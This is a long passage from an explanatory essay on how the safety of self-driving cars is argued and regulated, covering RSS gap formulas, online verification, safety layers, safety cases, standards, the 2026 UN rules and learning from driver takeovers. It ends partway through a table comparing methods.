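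*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that verification needs a mathematical definition of correct behaviour, which nobody has for recognising a pedestrian in an image. None of the tasks in the table involves proving that a car brakes for pedestrians. The traffic-sign tasks concern small changes to three photographs for each of three networks, and a proof about those photographs does not apply to any others. Verification works best for small networks with a few physical inputs, such as distance and speed, where people can write down what the output should be.

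### A rule for every plan

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which limits what the car may do with its neural network's output, without proving the network itself safe. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas.

Proponents of RSS concede that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car surrounded by others on a busy highway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never *causes* a crash and that makes up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where its view is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

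The rule about hitting someone from behind shows how the method works. The worst case is that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind goes on accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. Write v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ for the response time, *a* for the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* for the braking it is then sure to achieve, and *B* for the hardest braking of the front car. The smallest safe gap is

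v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which works in the rear car's favour.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles an hour. The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 4. The front car brakes at 8. The gap must be

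10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 | 12.8 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 2 | 95.5 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 | 45.4 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 65.4 m |

Suppose the rear car keeps the required 40.4 metres, but worn tyres on a wet road let it brake at only 2 metres per second squared. If the front car makes its emergency stop, the rear car hits it at about 15 metres per second, or 33 miles an hour, despite having obeyed the rule.

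Given the right numbers, the proof is by induction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than the formula allows. The rear car then has its response time, after which it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until then. The formula ensures that the cars cannot touch in the meantime. The rear car therefore gets from one safe moment to the next without a collision, and the same argument repeats for the rest of the trip.

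On an ordinary multi-lane road, the car can apply the rule to each surrounding vehicle separately and obey the strictest resulting limit. This keeps the calculation fast even in heavy traffic.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that Mobileye's rules were not written in formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences rigorously. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly fixes this by stating the rules for driving ahead and braking in a form that the theorem prover KeYmaera X can check, and proving that they prevent collisions. It also extends the proof to code generated from the formal model, which guards against programmers making mistakes when they turn the rules into code. The proof still depends on the values of *b* and *B*.

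Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than *B*, the proof fails and there might be an accident. They respond that every driver relies on similar assumptions and that regulators should set reasonable values. These values could differ for wet roads, ice and snow, but the car would then have to recognise those conditions.

### Always keeping a way to stop

A formula for the gap between a car and the one ahead suits cars in lanes. In online verification, the car computes while driving whether it still has a safe way out of its particular situation. Pek, Althoff and colleagues developed a well-known version in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, which *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) cites.

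The car needs a model of where everyone else could go. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), a survey, describes how reachability analysis estimates every position that the car and other road users could occupy. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains what happens next:

1. The car starts in a safe state, with a verified path to a stop already in memory.
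2. The planner proposes a new plan.
3. The program checks whether the car, after following the first part of the plan, would still have a path to a safe state that crosses none of the positions others could reach.
4. If so, the car follows the plan and stores the new stopping path.
5. If not, the planner adjusts the plan and tries again. If nothing passes, the car follows the stopping path it already has.

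Suppose a car is doing 20 metres per second in fog with 51 metres of clear road in view. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the rate that *Tackling Occlusions* used, it needs 50 metres to stop. The policy proposes holding that speed for another tenth of a second. That would leave only 49 metres in view if the fog did not lift, so the program rejects the plan and the car starts to brake, even if the policy failed to treat the fog as a hazard.

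A gentler braking rate also makes the car more hesitant. The stop is more comfortable but takes longer, so other people could reach more places before it ends, and the program rejects more plans.

Later systems use the same basic approach. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each software component that proposes a manoeuvre to also supply a fail-safe path that is free of collisions under worst-case predictions. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the idea to driving decisions made by a large language model, a kind of model known for confident mistakes. It uses the most likely movements of other cars to rule out plans that would break traffic rules, and all their possible movements to rule out collisions. In parallel, it computes a way to reach a state that will stay safe indefinitely.

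That last feature matters because the guarantee may otherwise cover only a short time. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes RSS and Althoff's work as ensuring that a car will not cause a collision within the next one or two seconds. *SanDRA* claims more, but its claim also holds only if vehicles move as its models assume and measurement errors stay within the limits they set.

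### A safety layer on real streets

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested a simpler safety layer at Woven Planet, a Toyota company. They trained a planner to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, then ran its output through a small set of hand-written checks.

The layer checks that the car can physically follow the planned path and that the path doesn't break traffic rules, for example by running a red light or leaving the road. It also compares the path with the predicted positions of everyone nearby. If the path fails any check, the layer generates simple alternatives that hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and picks the remaining one closest to the original plan.

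Vitelli and colleagues ran the planner with and without the layer on 80 hours of recorded traffic, in 25-second scenes. The other vehicles could slow down for the simulated car but otherwise kept to their recorded paths. Collisions fell from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, a drop of 95%. Near misses fell by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%. Passive behaviour, which means driving much more slowly than the human in the recording and falling behind, rose by 29.5%.

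The layer also kept collisions close to zero for planners that were trained on less than 50 hours of data and drove badly without it. This supports the claim that fixed rules can protect a car from a changing policy. The rules caught errors that a person would call elementary, such as cutting corners and treating a bus as if it were about as long as a car.

The layer did not guarantee safety, since 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles remained. That figure counts any approach within five centimetres of a road edge, an obstacle or another road user, so it isn't comparable with real crash rates. In one failure, the planner had already brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer had no rule about closeness to the line and did not fully allow for errors in predicting other drivers, so the alternative path left too little room.

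The team then drove just over 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, which shows how often the rules overrode the learned plan in real traffic. The drive was too short to show much about crashes. Even at the simulated rate of about one collision every 217 miles, it would have had about an even chance of finishing without one.

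### Rules act on what the perception software outputs

A rule about following distance depends on the other car's position, which the safety layer gets from perception software that is usually learned. SafetyNet could stop its planner from hitting a bus because the layer had a good estimate of the bus's size. In the 2023 Cruise crash, the software misjudged the position of the bus's rear, so even a perfect rule would have calculated a safe gap to the wrong place. Mistaking a wall for open road is worse still, because the rule then has no object to measure a distance to.

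The guarantee also requires a rule for each hazard. The rules of RSS mostly concern other road users, so they would not have kept a car out of the flood in San Antonio. Engineers can add rules for water, fallen power lines and wet concrete, but the list of hazards has no known end. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write the general goal of an emergency-braking system as EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking from any state in a known set S of safe states leaves the car within S. They stress that sensors give a noisy and incomplete view of the world. The braking system can therefore satisfy the formula for the car's estimated state while the real state lies outside S.

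Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that sensing mistakes can still cause crashes, but they argue that perception is easier to test than planning. Other drivers respond to what the car does, so a recording cannot show how they would react to a new plan. But a lorry looks much the same whichever policy controls the car, so engineers can record images once and test each new version of the perception software on them. This is a fair point, though if a policy lets the car drift towards the kerb, its cameras will capture the road from angles that are rare in recordings of human driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this effect minor and propose to correct for it by altering the recorded data.

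### Three sensors and one assumption

Fixed safety rules still depend on extremely reliable perception. One proposal sets a target of one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours, which is longer than any developer can test. It therefore uses three separate subsystems built on different technologies, such as camera, radar and lidar, and decides by vote whether a situation is dangerous.

The vote goes wrong only if at least two subsystems are wrong at once. Let *p* be the chance that one subsystem misses a danger in an hour. If the subsystems fail independently, the chance that a given pair fails together is p². To allow for some connection between failures, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues multiply this by a number *c*, which is 1 if the failures are independent and larger if they tend to coincide. There are three pairs, so the chance of a missed danger is at most 3cp². False alarms can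 also be dangerous, because the car may brake hard in front of someone, and they add the same amount. The total is at most

6cp².

With c = 1, this falls to one in a billion when *p* is about 0.000013, or one mistake in 77,000 hours. Each subsystem then needs on the order of 100,000 hours of testing, which a company can manage, instead of a billion.

The saving depends entirely on *c*. Take p = 0.00001, and suppose the lidar also misses one in every hundred of the dangers the camera misses, perhaps in heavy spray behind a lorry. The pair then fails together once in 10 million hours. If the failures were independent, that would happen once in 10 billion hours, so *c* is 1,000 and the bound is a thousand times higher.

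A test of 100,000 hours would not reveal this, because the expected number of joint failures in that time is 0.01. The engineers would almost certainly see none, just as they would if the sensors were independent. They can rely on such a short test only by assuming that the sensors are nearly independent, and the test is far too short to check that assumption.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend it on physical grounds. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while stray metal objects cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but the camera tends to miss things and the lidar tends to report things that aren't there, and the calculation treats these as separate kinds of error. The sensors would also make the car slow down in thick fog, so a false alarm would do less harm. These are good reasons to expect a modest *c*, but they don't establish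 its value. They also don't cover faults that arise after the sensors have collected their data, as when the Cruise taxi's software rejected correct lidar data.

### A crash that is nobody's fault

Even with perfect sensing, RSS guarantees only that the car will not be to blame for a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car following another along a highway at the required distance. The leading car swerves at the last moment and reveals a third car stopped in the lane. If there is traffic on both sides, the following car may be unable to avoid hitting the stopped car, even though it would not be to blame.

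Under RSS the following car has done nothing wrong, because it may assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. The car ahead broke that rule but was not in the crash, so, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't clear that anyone is responsible. Similarly, a car passing a parked bus may assume that no hidden pedestrian will run out faster than a set speed. If a child runs out faster than that, the car can hit the child without breaking a rule. Althoff's method similarly leaves out movements for which the other party alone would be to blame, according to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories*.

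Supporters answer that a car could hardly drive in a city if it prepared for a stationary vehicle in front of every car it followed, or a child behind every bus. RSS also requires the car to swerve or brake to avoid someone else's mistake when it can do so without causing another crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone followed the rules, there would be no collisions. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the approach to automatic braking in cars that people drive, which would bring human drivers closer to following the rules.

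The first answer is convincing, and it applies to any driver. The last describes roads where every human and machine follows the rules, but robotaxis share the road with people who tailgate. For the family of the child behind the bus, finding that the car was not to blame settles only a legal question. The guarantee is still valuable because it would eliminate crashes caused by the car's own planning, but a regulator cannot use it to work out how many people will be hurt.

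### The price of caution

At 20 metres per second, a gap of 40.4 metres is about two seconds of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that people on highways commonly keep much less than a second and a half. Other drivers are likely to move into the space that a rule-following car leaves, and the car then has to fall back to restore the gap. SafetyNet's increase in passive driving suggests that this problem is real, although SafetyNet used different rules.

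Mobileye designed RSS with this in mind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject rules that would make a car too timid to merge, and *Vision Zero* likewise argues that the model permits agile driving. They do this by choosing moderate assumptions. If the rule assumed that every car ahead could stop instantly, the gap in the example would grow to 65.4 metres and the proof would hold however hard the front car braked. Assuming that the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared lets traffic flow better, but the car behind may crash if the front car brakes at 10.

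Somebody therefore has to decide how rare such braking must be before the car may ignore it. Mathematics can be used to work out the consequences of each choice, but not to make it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would leave the decision to regulators, who would have to judge how much risk the public should accept in return for cars that keep up with the traffic.

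## The view that a guarantee is not needed, only acceptable risk

Driverless taxi companies claim only that the risk remaining within a stated operational design domain is one society can accept. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes "avoidance of unreasonable risk" as central to many leading methods in car safety, including ISO 26262, a standard for faults such as a failed sensor or a software bug. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".

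Society also accepts the risk from brakes, airbags and airliners, all of which occasionally fail. The design domain, meaning the conditions a car is designed to drive in, makes the question more manageable, because a company that cannot show acceptable risk in snow can keep its cars parked when it snows. The company must then argue in a safety case that the risk is acceptable in the conditions where its cars do drive.

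### One claim, from argument to evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. For example, a hypothetical taxi service might run in a city at night, at up to 30 miles an hour. Its developer claims that the car yields to pedestrians reliably enough that the risk of hitting one is not unreasonable. Nobody can test that claim directly, so the developer splits it into narrower ones.

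| Narrower claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects a pedestrian from at least 40 metres away | Recordings of night crossings that engineers kept out of training | The recordings include few children or wheelchair users |
| The car gives way once it has detected the pedestrian | Simulated crossings at many speeds and angles | Real pedestrians hesitate and turn back in ways the simulated ones do not |
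| The car can stop in time | Braking tests on dry and wet tracks | Ice, or tyres more worn than those in the tests |
| The car slows down when fog or dirt shortens its view | Trials with dirty sensors and artificial fog | The car fails to notice that its view has shortened |
| The company finds out about near misses and corrects their causes | Driving logs and outside reports | The car logs nothing when it fails to see the pedestrian |

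The developer must show that the narrower claims together establish the broad one. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car stops within about 22 metres. If a wet road halves the braking, it needs about 37 metres. Detecting a pedestrian at 40 metres leaves enough room in both cases. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead can't be detected that early, so the developer also needs a claim about how slowly the car passes parked vehicles.

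Suppose the car detects the pedestrian in time in all 3,000 recorded crossings. If the recordings are independent and typical of the service, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the car is late in fewer than about one crossing in 1,000. A fleet that meets a million crossings a year could still be late about 1,000 times. Most late detections would not end in a collision, since many pedestrians wait or the car may already be slowing, but the developer would have to show that too. If it can't, it could collect far more recordings, add a second detector and show that the two rarely fail together, or lower the car's speed, since at 20 miles an hour the car stops within about 11 metres on a dry road.

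The brake tests remain valid after retraining, but engineers must rerun the recordings and simulations with the new policy. If they trained it on crossings the old policy got wrong, they also need new recordings, because success on those crossings no longer shows how the car handles crossings it wasn't trained on.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo's 2020 account of its method divides the work into three layers: the hardware, the driving behaviour and the operation of the fleet. Reviewers go through the results from all three in a set order, then apply engineering judgement to the area where the cars will drive. After launch, the company monitors whether the cars meet the metrics it based the approval on.

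The company also needs evidence about driverless operation before it removes the driver. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes one way to get it. Whenever a safety driver took the wheel, engineers simulated what would have happened if nobody had intervened. Of the 47 contacts with other road users and objects that Waymo reported, 29 occurred only in these simulations. Counting only real collisions would have made the software look better than it was. But the results depend on how the simulated road users react. If they avoided collisions more readily than real people do, the simulations would miss some collisions.

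Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo later presented the company's approach as a safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). They usefully added that a developer must justify its acceptance criteria as well as show that the car meets them. In the invented example, the developer would have to defend the choice of 40 metres. Waymo's papers explain this method in general terms but do not give outsiders the full evidence for each release.

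### What the standards require of learned software

ISO 26262 covers failures such as a broken camera, while ISO 21448 also covers cases where the camera and neural network both work but still miss a pedestrian in a dark coat. Under ISO 21448, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The standard applies to both learned and hand-written software.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, specifically covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Under it, developers must turn a safety requirement for the car into requirements for the network and its data. For the night-time detector, they might specify how many recordings must show rain, dark clothing or wheelchairs, and then check that the data matches. They must also investigate the causes of the network's errors, build an argument that the remaining errors are tolerable, and keep monitoring after release.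 The document doesn't set a maximum error rate that applies to every network.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product and an independent assessment of it. Its long lists of prompts remind developers of things they may have forgotten, including gaps in the training data and the effects of retraining. The standard ties measurements on the road to particular claims. If a developer has claimed at most one late detection per million crossings and the fleet records three per million, the developer must investigate and correct the car or the safety argument, even if nobody was hurt. Koopman, who doubts that anyone can certify a learned driver for all conditions, was the principal author of UL 4600.

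### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulations legally require much of this method in countries that apply them.

A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, meaning an organised way of finding risks, assigning responsibility for them and acting on them throughout the product's life. It must also submit a safety case showing that the driving system is "free from unreasonable risk", as Connected Automated Driving puts it in *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that each test environment is credible. For example, it can check a simulator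 by repeating a track test in it and comparing the results.

After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report serious occurrences to the authorities. Each car must also record safety-relevant data. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that this data helps investigators determine whether the person or the system was driving, and whether the car followed the right procedure when it ended a trip early.

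Monitoring is more useful if it gives warning before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on American recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. If a random crash were compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the crash would score as riskier about 88% of the time on following distance and about 83% of the time on time to collision. But the recordings are of human drivers. If a self-driving car fails to recognise something and keeps driving towards it, the car's own data may show neither warning sign.

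Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits learned software because if regulators published 20 test scenes, a developer could train on them until the car passed, and passing would be little evidence of how the car would handle any other scene. However, the authority has to understand and judge an argument, which is harder than reading a test score.

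### As safe as which human?

The regulation requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That standard excludes drunk drivers and people reading their phones, who make ordinary crash statistics worse, so a manufacturer can't simply compare its cars with everyone on the road.

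According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises the proposed guidance, a manufacturer may build a model of a reference driver, describe the behaviour expected of a good driver, or combine approaches. It must explain its choice, but no approach is presumed better than the others.

The choice of reference driver can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car doing 30 miles an hour. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops after 25 metres. A driver who brakes equally hard but takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 35 metres, and hits the pedestrian at about 17 miles an hour. An automated car that hits the pedestrian at 10 miles an hour does better than the second driver and worse than the first. Both reaction times are plausible for a careful person, particularly at night.

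### Updates and remote staff

The regulation is less settled on retraining. A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 156, requires manufacturers to manage software updates and work out whether an update affects an existing approval. Working this out is difficult for a learned policy, since retraining can have side effects that nobody tested for. The working group's list for a second phase includes "system updates and thresholds", and its draft amendments are due by January 2029, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

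In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that auditors examine how a company handles its data, develops its models and controls changes to them. Authorities would then not have to approve every model update. This would suit frequent retraining much better than approving each one. But it would shift much of the checking from the car to the company, and a well-run company can still release a driving policy that has become worse at recognising floods.

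End-to-end networks are also on the list. According to Japan's paper on them, engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Such networks also make a safety case harder to divide into parts. If a network has no separate output for "pedestrian", the developer cannot measure how well it detects pedestrians at 40 metres and can only test whether the car gives way to them.

*Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that the draft contained 19 references to remote functions but defined only remote termination, which means disabling automated driving from a distance until someone lifts the ban. In October 2026 Britain proposed separate UN categories for remote termination, fleet management, assistance and driving, and suggested that new rules might cover how a car should perform when the remote help it relies on does not arrive. That can happen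 when too many cars need help at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. A safety case that relies on remote assistants therefore has to include evidence of how quickly they answer on the worst day as well as on an average one.

### When the rules take effect

News reports give different dates. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives "roughly one month" from the vote, while *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, quotes a UN official who expects January 2027. The forum held two votes on the same day, under two treaties that work differently.

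Under the 1958 Agreement, the rules are UN Regulation No. 185. The formal notice to member countries, dated 30 July 2026, gives them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties object, which means at least 13, the regulation will be adopted and take effect on the same day, probably at the end of January 2027. That many objections seems unlikely, since more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and those that did all supported the rules. A country can still choose not to apply them.

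The 1998 Agreement includes the United States, Canada and China. Under it, the vote itself established the rules, as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, but did not make them law in any country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give reasons if it decides that it cannot. The rules therefore have no common starting date, and "roughly one month" is wrong for both treaties.

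Under the 1958 Agreement, a car approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 Agreement has no such arrangement, so China, for example, is writing its own, more detailed rules based on the UN draft.

### Approval before sale, or correction afterwards

The 1958 Agreement relies on type approval, in which a government authority examines a vehicle's design before the manufacturer may sell the vehicle. The European Union already does this for fully automated vehicles, and the European Commission requires manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks over its lifetime.

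Under the United States' system of self-certification, a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets federal safety standards for things such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and no federal authority has to approve the design first. These standards do not measure how well a computer drives. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can investigate after something goes wrong and order a recall if it finds an unreasonable risk. Some states, including California, also require permits.

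The US delegation supported the UN rules, but that doesn't commit the US to type approval. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the text as a framework for countries to regulate automated vehicles, and Inside Global Tech notes that a designated assessor may review the safety case instead of an approval authority. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance but cannot force a developer to write a safety case or show it to anyone. The public can comment until July 2027.

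Under self-certification, Waymo discovered the fault on a public road during the San Antonio flood and filed a recall ten days later. An approval authority would have read the safety case before the car was deployed, but it would have caught the fault only if it had asked what the car does when it detects deep water on a fast road. Approval gives someone outside the company a chance to ask such questions. It also takes time, during which a safer car may be waiting for permission while people continue to drive themselves.

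### Can a developer argue its own case?

The developer writes the safety case, chooses most of the evidence and earns money if the case is accepted. Safety cases in other industries show that this conflict of interest is a serious problem. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that they had missed dangers that a careful analysis should have revealed.

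Supporters reply that the developer understands the system best and that someone else can check its work. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, and the UN rules add audits and official review. These measures help, but a reviewer mostly sees what the developer supplies. In a working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain pointed out that some requirements in the new UN regulation have no matching provision for assessing them. Recorded data and compulsory reports are valuable because they can contradict the developer's original safety case. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than final proof that the technology works.

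### What a good average can hide

Suppose that human drivers in a city injure 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians in a year, and that automated cars covering the same distance would injure 30 of each. Total injuries would fall by 40%, but injuries to pedestrians would rise by 50%. The people who benefit would mostly be passengers, and the additional injuries would be to pedestrians, who did not choose to ride in an automated car.

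An average can also excuse single acts that nobody would tolerate from a person, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

Developers can respond by making separate claims for pedestrians, children and particular offences, and requiring the car to satisfy all of them. This is a good answer in principle, and a safety case suits it better than a single crash rate does, but there may be little evidence for some of the claims. If only 30 of the 3,000 night crossings involve a wheelchair user, detecting all 30 in time shows only that the car detects fewer than about one wheelchair user in ten too late. The developer can collect more such crossings on a test track, but only if it has already identified wheelchair users as a group to test.

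### Who decides what is unreasonable?

The definition in ISO 26262 refers to society's moral concepts, which engineers cannot look up. Sidley notes that the UN rules also avoid a single, bright-line performance metric. A critic can fairly object that a company could call almost any level of risk reasonable.

Supporters answer that the law already judges human drivers by whether they took reasonable care, a standard nobody has ever reduced to a number. They add that a fixed limit on deaths per mile would not account for who died or whether the car had run a red light. But a court judges one driver after one crash, with evidence from both sides, whereas a safety case has to show in advance that the risk from thousands of cars is acceptable. The pedestrians who bear part of that risk usually have no chance to argue against the safety case.

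Two authorities could also disagree about the same case. Countries under the 1958 Agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer might take its case to the most lenient country and then sell the car in the others. An official in one country may therefore decide what counts as an unreasonable risk on another country's streets. The UN has set up a workshop, running until November 2028, in which countries compare how they interpret the rules.

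## The view that more training will remove the human, up to Level 5

Tesla and Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, expect learned policies to improve until a human backup adds nothing. They rely mainly on more data, larger networks and more training. They also want one policy that can drive anywhere, instead of a system that engineers adapt to each new city. Complete success would mean Level 5, a car that can drive wherever a human can.

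### Rare events in a large fleet

Tesla can collect data from its customers' cars as well as its taxis. By October 2025, customers had driven over six billion miles with the supervised software, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). By mid-2026, about 1.5 million people were paying for it, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). A fleet this size repeatedly encounters situations that a single driver might see once in a lifetime.

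In the earlier invented example, a car meets each of a million kinds of odd situation once in a billion miles. After a company has recorded 200 million miles, its cars still meet an unrecorded kind about every 1,200 miles. After six billion miles, it has recorded all but 0.25% of the kinds, so its cars meet an unrecorded one only about every 400,000 miles.

The gain is smaller if some situations are rarer still. If there are another million kinds, each of which turns up once in 100 billion miles, six billion miles of driving will include only about 6% of them, and the cars will still meet a new one about every 106,000 miles. Supporters answer that training doesn't need to cover every situation, because a network trained on enough variety learns general lessons, such as slowing down for anything large in the lane. The Fail2Drive tests gave this answer some support where braking was enough,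 but much less where the car needed an unfamiliar manoeuvre.

A recording also helps little until something picks it out from billions of uneventful miles. In a supervised car, the driver does this by taking the wheel. The takeover marks a place where the driver's choice differed from the policy's, and the driver's next actions are an example of what the policy might have done instead.

A general policy would also make expansion cheaper. A company that relies on detailed maps and local tuning must repeat some of that work in every city. If one policy can handle roads it wasn't trained on, the company can skip most of that work.

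### What scaling laws measure

Researchers have found that a network's error often falls along a predictable curve as they add data. If D is the amount of data, the curve usually has the form

error = c + a/Dᵇ.

Here c is the error that no amount of data removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their experiments. The exponent b determines how much more data is needed to reduce the rest of the error. Halving that part takes about ten times as much data if b is 0.3, and about a thousand times as much if b is 0.1.

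*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) found such a curve for models that predict traffic and plan a path through it. With 500,000 hours of driving data, performance improved as a power law of the computing power used for training. The models also did better in simulations where their own actions changed what happened next, which accurate copying alone does not guarantee. The best way to use more computing power was to increase the size of the model about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) estimates how much extra data a given improvement requires, based on training a simple end-to-end network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving.

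These experiments are good evidence that scale improves driving models in general, but the curves show averages. If one scene in a million is a flood, a model that goes from always failing in floods to never failing in them improves its average by one in a million, too little to see on a graph. The curve can also keep falling while the model gets no better at handling floods.

Tesla is relying on a larger network in version 15, which has roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier versions, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*. A larger network can learn more, but no one can tell from its size how often it fails in rare scenes.

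### How a takeover becomes a lesson

A raw recording of a takeover is a poor lesson, for reasons that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, set out. Like the team that studied city buses, they want to catch mistakes that precede the takeover and to avoid overfitting. They add that some drivers take the wheel although the policy has done nothing wrong. Their method deals with all of this in six steps:

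1. The car saves the last seconds before the takeover, including the position and speed of everyone nearby.
2. A prediction model, trained on the policy's own driving history, generates 1,000 guesses at where each road user will be a second later. If the model gives the real position a probability below 0.01%, the movement counts as unfamiliar.
3. The program works back from the takeover to find when each road user first moved in an unfamiliar way. The movement from then until the takeover is the "reason" for the takeover.
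4. If nobody moved in an unfamiliar way, the program discards the recording.
5. Otherwise, a simulator rebuilds the scene in many variants. In some, the pedestrian rushes out as in the recording and then reacts to the car. In others, the pedestrian behaves differently from the start and may never rush out at all.
6. The policy practises on these variants by reinforcement learning, with rewards for speed and progress and a penalty for collisions.

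The harmless variants in step 5 matter because a policy that practised only with reckless pedestrians could learn to stop for all of them.

Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 disengagements from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. They rebuilt 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of a car cutting in, using the CARLA simulator, and trained on no more than 5% of each type. A policy trained on plain replays of the recordings collided in 45% of the pedestrian tests. The policy trained with the full method had no collisions in those tests, passing 82% and getting stuck in the rest. In the cut-in tests, collisions fell from 42% to 6%.

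The results depended heavily on when practice began. When the team started it at the moment of the takeover, the policy hardly improved, because the mistake had already happened. When they started it at random moments, the policy became overly cautious and got stuck in 39% of the pedestrian tests.

The filter in step 4 also worked well on the team's own test. It correctly discarded 92.5% of 2,400 frames of normal driving, which stood in for needless takeovers. It also discarded about the same share of 600 frames where the error came from the perception software, which had missed rubbish on the road, and not from the planner.

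But the filter uses only the movements of other road users. The team chose this definition because most takeovers caused by the policy involve something that moves. If a driver had been on board in San Antonio and had grabbed the wheel, step 4 would probably have discarded the recording, because a flooded road does not move.

### Late and needless corrections

Other teams have tried different ways of learning from takeovers. In *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a program takes over instead of a human driver. Yang and colleagues' method, DTCCL, uses takeovers from city buses. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, and moved the human corrections to an earlier moment. The scores below come from different tests, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

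| Method | Who took over | Test | Before | Simple retraining | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRARL | Robotaxi drivers | Rebuilt pedestrian and cut-in scenes, share passed | Not reported | 55% and 58% | 82% and 81% |
| TakeAD | A program with exact data from the simulator | 220 simulated routes, driving score | 61.8 | 63.6 | 71.4 |
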